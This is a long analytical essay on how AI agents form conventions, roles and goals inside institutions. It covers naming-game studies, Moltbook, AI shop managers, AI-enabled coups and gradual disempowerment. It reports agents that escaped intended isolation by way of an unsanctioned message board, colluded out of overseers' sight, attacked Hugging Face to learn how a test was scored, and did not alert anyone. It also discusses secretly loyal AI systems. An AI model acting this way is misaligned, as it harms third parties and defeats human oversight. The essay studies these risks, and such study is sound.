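One reason for that order is that a rule applies to existing roles and steps. Suppose the ministry requires two officials to check every refusal. An agent that can change the process could add a screening step that sends weak applications back as "incomplete". If 1,000 applications a month used to end in refusal and the new step returns 900 of them, the rule protects only the remaining 100 applicants, even though nobody has broken or rewritten it.

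The order is not strict, because rules can also determine who may change the structure. If the law lets only the minister add a step, the agent needs her approval to add one. That law would be close to what Ostrom called a constitutional rule. It would outrank anything the agent could build.

### Four steps towards a changed institution

"Self-organisation" can describe very different things that AI agents do. Four steps are worth separating, here with the example of agents that process claims for an insurance company:

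1. *Dividing a task.* One agent reads the claim forms while another checks the photographs.
2. *Forming conventions.* The agents all come to mark doubtful claims "amber", though nobody told them to.
3. *Creating lasting channels or roles.* The agents begin consulting one particular agent before they pay large claims, and agents that the company starts a month later do the same.
4. *Changing an institution that binds people.* Customers must send whatever that agent asks for, and staff can't pay a claim without its approval.

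Agents can stop at any of these steps. Changing an institution reduces people's control most directly, though a private channel between agents can also make it harder for the company to know what they are doing. Institutional change also requires the most evidence to establish. A researcher can use a message log to show that agents divided a task, but showing that they changed an institution would require finding people who must now behave differently and ruling out that a manager made the change.

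### How a group of agents settles on a convention

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language models would settle on a shared convention without being told to. They repeatedly paired 24 agents at random, and each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five encounters but was not told that it belonged to a group.

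All four models tested nevertheless settled on a single letter, three of them within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, an agent running on the model Llama 3.1 kept its letter 99.4 percent of the time after a match in its first encounter and switched 97.3 percent of the time after a mismatch. A letter that gets slightly ahead therefore produces more matches, which lead more agents to keep it.

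Groups settled on M more often than on Q. New agents chose M 50.8 percent of the time, a difference from 50 percent that chance could explain. By the third encounter, however, an agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. This asymmetry pushed whole groups towards M, and testing a single new agent would not have revealed it.

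Flint Ashery and colleagues then added "committed" agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2 percent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 percent. In a newer test, reported in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six committed agents in a population of 24 completely overturned a convention in 162 encounters.

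Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that as groups grow, they settle on the same word more predictably, until chance hardly matters. Some groups settled on the word that their members disfavoured when tested alone.

Critics object that such behaviour looks the same as data leakage, in which a model repeats what was in its training text. The researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). The dispute affects predictions about whether agents would form conventions in situations nobody has written about. The finding about committed agents depends less on it, because they could change a group's convention whether the group remembered the game or worked it out.

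In these experiments any agent could meet any other, so no position was better than another. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents fixed partners. In one simulated network of 10,000 agents, about half had four or five partners, while a few had as many as 100.

| Where the committed agents were | Median share needed to overturn a convention | Number of agents |
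|---|---|---|
| Best-connected places | 3% | 300 |
| Random places | 16% | 1,600 |
| Worst-connected places | 35% | 3,500 |

This is unusually direct support for the claim that agents' positions can matter more than their numbers, though it comes from a game with two words. Each simulated agent also followed a table of choice probabilities that researchers had extracted from a model beforehand, instead of running a live model. The agents in all these studies formed conventions, but the researchers decided which agents met, so the agents could not create their own channels or roles.

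### An organisation that nobody planned

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended each to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had set up without permission. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

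The board's founder was in charge only at first. About ten hours after it started the board, another agent with the same task arrived, and the founder gave the newcomer a dossier of its own work. The newcomer became a key coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. No person had appointed it. Its share of assignments fell as other coordinators became active.

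Conventions formed on the board much as they had in the naming game, but here no researchers awarded points for agreement. On 9 July an agent announced a mailbox for its replies, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent apparently had the same idea, because the main listing had become too long to read easily. Other agents began using mailboxes, and at least one wrote in its reasoning that it was copying "this new convention".

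The agents also used words such as HOLD, VETO and "owner" to manage shared files. In one case a file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown during which others could veto the plan, and then restored the file. The owner later thanked it. The veto period could also be a formality. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan and went ahead when none came.

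Some of the channels and roles the agents created outlasted the agents that began them, though they lasted days rather than years. Many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators METR had identified in the attack. The next day another agent was coordinating work. After a case of mistaken identity, it began signing its messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents posted keys for such signatures. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice.

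They also began to treat the board as an authority. One agent asked on the board for permission to email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed the email, and the first complied. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting people to what was happening, but none of them alerted anyone.

Chin and colleagues distinguish vertical alignment, in which the goals of a system's parts agree with those of the whole, from horizontal alignment, in which the parts' goals agree with one another. On the board, horizontal alignment grew, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the others. Vertical alignment weakened, because many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway. An organisation that judged its agents only by how well they cooperated would have missed this problem.

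Even so, the agents did not change any institution that binds people. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its development of new models and worked on its safeguards, but people made those decisions in response to the attack.

The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, had only six days at OpenAI. The company chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that, apart from any omissions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and those agents often made mistakes. The message count is more reliable than the estimates of who directed whom, because it comes from a copy of the board.

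During the period investigated, the agents never found a general way to fool the test's scoring, and METR could not tell how much of their coordination had helped and how much had distracted them. The board may not have been an isolated case. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, but the investigation did not cover that.

### How much of Moltbook was people

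Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, looked like self-organisation on a much larger scale. It opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents had registered within three days. They appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism, write manifestos against humanity and invent a private language.

People were behind much of the activity on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts operating the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. A security flaw also let people post as any agent.

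To estimate how many agents were acting by themselves, Li used the timing of their posts. The software that ran most of them woke each agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, but a person could prompt an agent at any time. Li measured how much the gaps between an agent's posts varied using the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the average gap. An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores above 1.

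Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5, which Li treats as a sign of autonomy. Another 54.8 percent scored above 1, which suggests that people were intervening. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced started with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of all comments.

Timing is an imperfect guide to autonomy, though. An agent whose owner tells it to promote a cryptocurrency every four hours would look autonomous even though a person chose what it posts. An agent could also post irregularly for reasons unrelated to people. Li found that promotional content and similar markers of human involvement were not associated with irregular timing. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public posts alone cannot show how much came from human prompting and how much from the agents.

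Agents on Moltbook probably formed conventions. *MoltNet* (2026) studied 148,000 of them and found that they converged on the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. The evidence that agents took on lasting roles is weaker. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that their interaction was a thin imitation of human behaviour online, without sustained exchange. About three quarters of the agents that at first looked autonomous to Li later disappeared from the data.

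People also kept the power to change Moltbook's structure, and the agents had no vote on the changes they made. Its operators took it offline for 44 hours after the security breach and required all owners to reconnect their agents. After the operators intervened against the four accounts that had flooded the site with comments, those accounts' share of activity fell from 32.1 percent to 0.5 percent. Meta had acquired the platform by March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

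### When people authorise agents to reorganise

A company can also give AI agents permission to create other agents, assign work or redesign a process. Software for this already exists, such as Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, which lets agents coordinate directly with one another. Permission makes the agents' power over how work is organised official, but they may still use it badly or not at all.

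In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) tested such powers in a simulated town built by their employer, Emergence AI. They ran five versions of the town for 15 days each, changing only the language models behind the agents. Each version had ten agents, who could propose new rules, software tools and agents. A proposal passed with 70 percent of the vote.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 percent of the votes were in favour. With Grok 4.1 Fast, all ten agents died within four days, and with GPT-5-mini no agent voted. Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85 percent as a sign of rubber-stamping, although they think the number of votes in the Claude town suggests real participation.

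No version of the town gained a new agent. In the version that mixed all four models, the agents approved a new member called Lux, and the town's records marked the proposal as implemented. The survivors prepared a welcome procedure and published a letter to Lux, but Lux never appeared. The agents had formal authority over their membership but no real power to change it. They were also using a voting system that people had designed, and no person had to obey their decisions.

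Evidence from real organisations is much thinner. The software company that He and colleagues studied comes closest, but its code reviews changed because an executive set a target, and the study does not show AI agents redesigning the process. The UAE's plan to hand much of its government's work to AI agents could affect far more people, but it is still a plan, and the Cabinet chose it, not AI agents. As of late 2026, there seems to be no well-documented case in which AI agents redesigned an institution and people then had to live with the result for years.

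Such cases may exist unnoticed. If an AI system proposes merging the insurance company's two claims teams and a manager approves, the company's records will probably attribute the merger to the manager. A researcher would need to know who first proposed it, whether the manager considered alternatives, and what happened after the company stopped using the system. The teams might stay merged simply because the manager liked the change. Whether she had lost control would depend, as it did for the head of purchasing, on how hard it would be for her to reverse the merger.

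## AI systems that set goals, and whose goals they are

The manager who merged the two claims teams presumably had an aim, such as paying claims faster. If an AI system had chosen that aim for her, it would have set a goal, and Meadows ranked goals above structure, rules and information. Organisations rarely ask AI to choose their ultimate purpose. More often they state a purpose in a few words and leave the AI system to work out what it means in practice.

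A *final goal* is something people want for its own sake. A *subgoal* is something they pursue to help achieve another goal, and a *proxy* is a measure that stands in for a goal that is hard to observe. The same thing can be a minor subgoal for one party and a major goal for another. Hiring one more driver is routine for the delivery company that Chin and colleagues describe, but getting the job may be the driver's most important goal of the year.

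### What an instruction leaves open

Suppose the directors of a phone company tell an AI system to "raise customer retention". Their final goal is a profitable company that customers are glad to use. Retention, the share of customers who are still there after a year, is a proxy for it. The company has 10,000 customers and 2,000 leave each year, so retention is 80 percent. The system could pursue any of these subgoals:

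| Subgoal | Customers at the start | Customers who leave | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 10,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| Repair the faults that drive 800 customers away | 10,000 | 1,200 | 88% |
| Make people phone to cancel, so that 1,000 give up | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Stop serving students (2,000 customers, of whom 1,000 leave) | 8,000 | 1,000 | 87.5% |

A system that only maximises retention will make customers phone to cancel. If the directors forbid that and repairs are expensive, it may drop student customers. Retention then rises by 7.5 points, but the company ends the year with 7,000 customers instead of 8,000.

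The directors gave the system only instrument independence, the freedom to choose the means but not the goal, which New Zealand's central bank also has. But the system's choice of means decided much of how the company treats its customers, including two policies the directors didn't choose, whom the company will serve and how easily people can leave.

A human manager with a retention bonus might make the same choices. The directors can protect themselves by also tracking the number of satisfied customers, or by requiring their approval for any change to the cancellation process. They can't list every unacceptable subgoal in advance, so they also need to see which subgoals the system has adopted while they can still reverse them.

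### Three ways to lose the power to set goals

The directors have delegated without losing control as long as they can withdraw the instruction. Chin and colleagues describe three ways a person or organisation can lose the power to set goals.

The most severe case is being *unable to set any goals*. When an autonomous weapon kills someone, that person can never set goals again. A milder example is an AI fault that shuts down trains or internet services, so that a company's board can't meet. The board can set goals again once service resumes.

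People can also be *partly unable to set goals* because they keep choosing unattainable ones, reason badly about them, or can't decide in one particular area. Chin and colleagues suggest that AI tools can create a false sense of productivity, so that people plan more than they can achieve. They give the weak example of an AI director at the chip company AMD, who complained that after an update in February 2026, Claude used 80 times as many requests to produce worse results. Her complaint mainly shows that her team depended on a tool its supplier could change. A clearer example is people who lose touch with reality during long conversations with chatbots and begin to pursue goals they could never reach.

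The third failure is being *unable to change goals*. Suppose the phone company spends £3 million on a system built around retaining customers, and the directors then decide to focus on attracting new ones instead. If changing the system would cost another £3 million, they may keep pursuing the old goal. The head of purchasing was stuck with a process in the same way after her analysts left.

Changing goals can also make things worse. Chin and colleagues imagine a government whose AI border monitoring becomes unreliable. The government sends troops to guard the border during repairs, and the neighbouring country takes this for aggression, which creates a risk of war.

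### A seat on the board

In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that SKAI, a neural network, had become an independent member of its board of directors with voting rights. The fund's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members, alongside the prime minister, who chairs the board. However, it labels only four members as independent directors, all of them people.

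SKAI analyses the fund's documents and the board's decisions since 2008. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*, SKAI has taken part in six board meetings. There seems to be no public record of how it voted or whether its vote ever changed a decision.

SKAI has one of eight votes, which gives it little power. If a motion needs five votes, SKAI's vote changes the result only when exactly four of the other seven members are in favour. The government, as the fund's only shareholder, chooses the board and approves the fund's strategy, so it still sets the fund's final goals and could presumably remove SKAI. The news agency Fergana asked whether the appointment was simply a publicity stunt, and nothing the fund has published rules that out.

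SKAI may have more influence through its analysis, which the other members can use when they decide how to vote. That would give it power over information, but only indirect power over goals. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* sets a target of up to 70 percent of decisions "taken with AI support" within two years, as the fund extends its AI agents to the companies it owns. "AI support" could mean anything from a summary a director reads to a recommendation nobody checks, so reaching the target would show very little about who decides.

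### Shops with an AI manager

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, have given AI more room to make decisions, though in much smaller organisations. In 2025 they put an agent called Claudius, a modified version of Claude, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to "generate profits" by stocking popular products. Claudius gave too many discounts and lost money.

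Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash could set targets for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week. So people chose the final goal, and one AI system chose subgoals for another.

Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Cash would have seemed much stricter than it was to anyone who looked only at the number of discounts.

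The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic suspects that this happened in spite of Cash. Requiring Claudius to follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped more. This is weak evidence against Meadows's order, since rules did more good than a new goal-setter, but it may only show that Cash was bad at the job. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

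People could overrule both agents. Claudius couldn't pay for things directly, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. When it mistakenly announced that staff had elected a colleague named Mihir as chief executive, the people overseeing the project gave the position back to Cash.

Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a wider brief at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. Luna received $100,000 and a single directive, to turn it into a profitable business. It chose the stock, prices, opening hours and staff. According to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, the shop was down $62,000 after four months. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. Employees arrived late 27 times, and Luna replied with messages such as "no worries".

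In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna described approving orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without asking a person, and claimed that it could "technically" fire employees. That August, several outlets reported that it had done so, but according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna recommended the dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissal after Andon Labs eventually told it to look up the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* adds that Luna had first suggested only a formal warning and changed its recommendation after further guidance.

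Fortune (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes its businesses as having no human "decision-makers". This description is hard to reconcile with the dismissal, which people prompted and then approved. Luna also could not have dismissed anyone by itself, because the lab is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

Luna's final goal may be profit, but the founders had a different one. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that they opened the shop to find out what an AI manager can and can't handle, and a shop that loses money can serve that purpose quite well. Luna controlled many of the subgoals, but the founders could let it fail to make a profit, its only stated goal, and still achieve their own.

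### Control may have moved to other people

In all of these cases, people above the AI system still set the final goal. The main objection to the argument about leverage positions is therefore that an AI system in a high position may serve whoever trains or instructs it. In that case, the control that most people lose passes to a few other people, and humanity as a whole has not lost it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, follows this possibility to its extreme. Anyone who wants to seize a country has so far needed soldiers, officials and other staff to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop the attempt. If AI systems could do the work of those people, a leader would no longer need their consent. The report describes three ways this could happen:

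- *Open loyalty to one leader.* A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him even when he breaks the law.
- *Secret loyalty.* Someone at an AI company trains systems that seem to serve their users but will help that person take power. If those systems help to build later ones, they could pass the loyalty on.
- *Exclusive access.* A few people in a company or government can use AI for strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design that is far better than anyone else's.

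Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing systems for secret loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several groups. These measures are meant to stop a few people from controlling AI, and would do less against an AI system that pursued its own aims.

The report is a forecast about AI systems much more capable than those of 2025, and a coup is sudden, unlike the gradual shift of authority in the head of purchasing's office. But the report's point about cooperation also applies to ordinary organisations. A chief executive who wants a thousand employees to mislead customers has to persuade or pressure them, and some may resign or talk to a journalist. If a thousand copies of one AI system do the work, the executive may need to change only one instruction.

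Something like this happened on a small scale at xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on X. In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then published the instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

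For a few hours in May, one person seems to have decided what Grok, a chatbot with a huge audience, would talk about. Neither Grok nor its users had chosen the topic, and xAI's managers say they hadn't either. These episodes don't show that any users changed their minds. Both changes were also crude, so people caught them quickly. A subtler change, such as making Grok treat one group of newspapers as slightly more reliable, might have gone unnoticed for months.

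The objection is right that control can move to other people instead of leaving humanity, but that doesn't help the people who lose it. Chin and colleagues insist on asking who is in control. If a handful of executives directed the AI systems in every high-leverage position, humans would in a sense still be in control, but almost everyone would have no control.

### Goals that nobody chose

The objection fails where an AI system pursues a goal that no person gave it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are one example, since OpenAI had intended each to work on its test in isolation.

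Grok is a less clear case. In July 2025 it praised Hitler in replies on X. xAI apologised and blamed a change, live for about 16 hours, that included instructions to match the tone of other people's posts and not to worry about giving offence. People had written those instructions, but there is no sign that they wanted this result. That month, users also noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model could identify xAI as its developer and was trying to align itself with the company's views. If so, the model looked to Musk's opinions for guidance without being told to.

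The shopkeepers' generosity is probably another example. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful, which led it to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Anthropic chose to train Claude to be helpful, but nobody decided that a shop should close for the day because its manager can't refuse a request for time off.

To tell whether an AI system is serving someone else's goal or following one that nobody chose, an investigator can check who asked for the behaviour, who could have stopped it, and whether it changes when the instructions do. The investigator can also compare how the same model behaves for other owners. If a phone company's system makes cancelling difficult, and the same model does so for a gym and a newspaper, the cause is more likely to be the model's training than the wishes of the phone company's directors.

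| Behaviour | Did anyone ask for it? | What happened when people stepped in | Likely source of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's replies about South Africa | Yes, according to xAI | They stopped after xAI reversed the change | A person at xAI |
| Grok's praise of Hitler | Apparently not | It stopped after xAI removed the instructions | A side effect of people's instructions |
| Claudius's generosity | No, its instructions were to make a profit | Better instructions and procedures reduced it | Probably training |
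| The attack on Hugging Face | No | OpenAI contained the agents | The agents' own attempts to learn how the test was scored |

Luna was similarly lenient while running a different shop on a different version of Claude, which supports the explanation that training caused the leniency. But Andon Labs helped set up both shops, so its methods could also be the cause.

These checks would have trouble detecting a secret loyalty. A system with one might behave the same way under any instructions and any owner, which would look like an accident of training. To tell the difference, an investigator would need the training records and the names of everyone who could have altered them.

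People can also adopt a goal that an AI system is already pursuing. Suppose the phone company's directors never asked for a difficult cancellation process, but discover it after a year and keep it because they like the extra revenue. The goal is then theirs, and customers can fairly blame them for it.

### When AI changes what people want

Even when a goal can be traced to a person, that person may have got it from an AI system. The directors might want higher retention because an AI adviser has told them for years that it is the best sign of a healthy company. Meadows ranked the mindset from which goals arise above the goals themselves as a leverage point, and AI can affect that mindset without holding any position.

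*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models and their users form a feedback loop. Models learn people's beliefs from text and repeat them to users. The users then hold those beliefs more firmly and write more text, which later models learn from. Views become less varied, and a false belief may become permanent.

In a made-up example, three colleagues think the right price for a product is £10, £20 and £60. They consult an AI system that has learned from all of them and recommends the average, £30. Each moves halfway towards it, to £20, £25 and £45. The average is still £30, so if they keep doing this, they will all end up at £30. If the right price is £10, their average error is £20 both at the start and at the end. But at the end nobody has the right answer, whereas at the start one of them did and could have persuaded the others.

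Qiu and colleagues tested the hypothesis with simulations and with records of real conversations between people and GPT models. After new versions of GPT came out, the variety of concepts in the conversations dropped suddenly and stayed lower. The hypothesis predicts this, but there are other explanations. If a new version is better at programming, for instance, more people will use it to write code, and the conversations will become less varied even if nobody's beliefs have changed. Conversation records also can't show what people believe when they are not using a chatbot.

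An experiment can rule out some of these explanations. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics from their own cultures, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more Western in both content and style. The study measured what people wrote while using the tool, and their thinking may not have changed.

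*Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring goals. US Democrats and Republicans discussed political questions with a chatbot that the researchers had made liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among services such as education, welfare and public safety. Those who talked to a biased chatbot shifted their budgets towards its politics, even when they held opposing views. The participants held the high-leverage position throughout and could ignore the chatbot's advice. But the researchers had biased the chatbots on purpose, and the budgets were imaginary.

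Such shifts may not last. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of AI's effect on political opinions faded within months. People who consult the same assistant every day might have no chance to return to their earlier views, but nobody seems to have run a randomised experiment long enough to find out.

Lasting changes in values would also be hard to detect. Sharma and colleagues found no sign that users regretted distorted value judgements, but people whose values have changed will judge the change by their new values and may see nothing to regret.

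## How people can lose influence while still holding the top positions

According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, most people in a country could lose their influence even if humans held every leverage position and AI systems changed nobody's values. This is because companies and governments have served people partly out of need. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out its orders. Once AI can do what these people do, executives and ministers can more easily ignore them.

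Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions useful to them. One is deliberate action, such as voting or boycotting a company. The other requires no intent, because an institution that can't run without healthy, educated and fairly cooperative people has a reason to keep them that way. Kulveit and colleagues think the second matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy or a state without it.

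### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. Someone can buy a coffee because she has wages to spend and because farmers, drivers and baristas are paid enough to supply it. If AI does most of the work, workers no longer receive most of the money, and companies have less reason to produce what workers want. Unions also lose bargaining power, and an industry so harmful that people refuse to work in it can use AI instead.

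One reason for employers to replace people with AI systems is that they must pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, but have few such duties for AI. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which speeds up the replacement. Wages would not necessarily fall early enough to give much warning. In a simplified model in the paper, they rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before AI can do every task.

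Culture has also depended on people, because beliefs, customs and stories survive only if people pass them on. A movement that ruins its followers therefore eventually runs out of them. If AI systems also wrote and spread ideas, a destructive ideology could outlast the harm it did to its human followers. The paper's early example, a harmless one, is the moody, sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in 2023, which called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training text for later models, and even Llama 3.1, a model from another company, would take on a Sydney-like character after a few lines of prompting. People did much of the spreading, though, so Sydney is weak evidence about whether culture could continue without them.

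Governments have needed people to provide money, force and administration. Rulers who wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian ruler needs police officers, who may refuse an order. AI could generate the tax revenue, do the policing and help predict protests. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a leader might exploit this deliberately, but in the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, nobody has to plan anything. Ministers only have to keep choosing AI because it is cheaper and more reliable.

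A loss in one of these areas can spread to the others. Suppose AI takes over most paid work, and the government responds by taxing AI companies and sending everyone a monthly payment. People have money again, but they now depend on the government for it, and the government no longer needs taxes from their wages. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people have protected their income by relying more on the state. Meanwhile, the AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

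Nearly all the influence in this account belongs to people outside high-leverage positions. Individual nurses, taxpayers and conscripts can't set an institution's goals or write its rules. They have influence because there are many of them and their superiors would struggle without them.

### The power to withhold

If people produce 60 percent of an organisation's output and AI produces the rest, a strike by all the staff cuts output by 60 percent. If people produce only 5 percent some years later, a full strike cuts output by only 5 percent, even though people hold as many board seats as before.

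Suppose the staff object to a contract that brings in 2 percent of a year's output, and threaten a one-month strike unless the board drops it. The board cares only about output and believes the threat. If people produce 60 percent of output, a full strike would reduce the year's output by a twelfth of that, or 5 percent, so the board gives in.

| People's share of output | Cost if everyone strikes for a month | Cost if half of them strike | Does the board drop the contract? |
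|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% of a year's output | 2.5% | Yes, in both cases |
| 30% | 2.5% | 1.25% | Only if everyone strikes |
| 20% | 1.7% | 0.8% | No |
| 5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | No |

With a full strike, the staff can get their way on this decision only if they do more than 24 percent of the work. As AI takes over more of the work, their influence drops sharply at that threshold instead of declining gradually.

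The example assumes that AI keeps working while the staff are on strike. If the last 5 percent of the work is maintaining the computers, a strike by the few people who do it could stop everything, and they might have more power than the whole staff once had. But if AI can cover for the strikers, a strike stops less than their share of output suggests. Labour receives 60 percent of American GDP, but a general strike today would halt much more than that, because most machines still need someone to run them.

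People's share of the work may also be hard to measure. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. A team of two people and an AI system might replace ten people, and the team's output would still count as human work even if the AI made most of the judgements.

### States that live on oil

The closest thing to a real test comes from *rentier states*, which Kulveit and colleagues cite as a precedent. Their governments get most of their income from sources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens. When citizens pay little tax, they take less part in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

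*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI, draws the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on public services and jobs for citizens. These two countries are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, in which people live comfortably but have little say.

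Political scientists disagree about whether oil causes this. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. He found some evidence that low taxes and generous spending reduce the demand for democracy, and some that oil pays for repression.

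Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons can't separate the effect of oil from whatever else made those countries undemocratic. They followed individual countries over long periods, some back to the nineteenth century, and found that rising resource income did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did make countries less likely to become democratic, but only after governments took over oil industries from foreign companies in the 1970s and began to keep far more of the revenue.

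If Andersen and Ross are right, the timing fits the account quite well, because the harm appears when rulers start to receive the oil money. But failing to become a democracy is different from ceasing to be one, and Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Norway's example is only partly reassuring, because its government still taxes wages and its employers still need workers. Even in the most autocratic oil states, oil has never replaced soldiers or civil servants, so the evidence covers only one of the kinds of dependence that AI might end.

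### Who would own the AI, and who would tax it

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, Tom Davidson (2025) accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that humanity would lose its economic power. He argues that if AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to the people who own the systems and other capital. If the systems do earn wages, competition from new copies may drive those wages down, and governments can tax what is left. He adds that people could have AI invest for them, so they need not be worse investors than AI.

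Davidson therefore expects extreme inequality among people. He guesses that a future in which AI is aligned but everyone loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

A hypothetical example illustrates how much taxation could reduce that inequality. In a made-up country, labour receives 60 percent of income and capital 40 percent. The richest tenth of people earn a quarter of the wages and own 70 percent of the capital, so they receive 43 percent of all income, 15 points from wages and 28 from capital. If all income goes to capital, their share rises to 70 percent. A 45 percent tax on capital income, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would bring it back to 43 percent.

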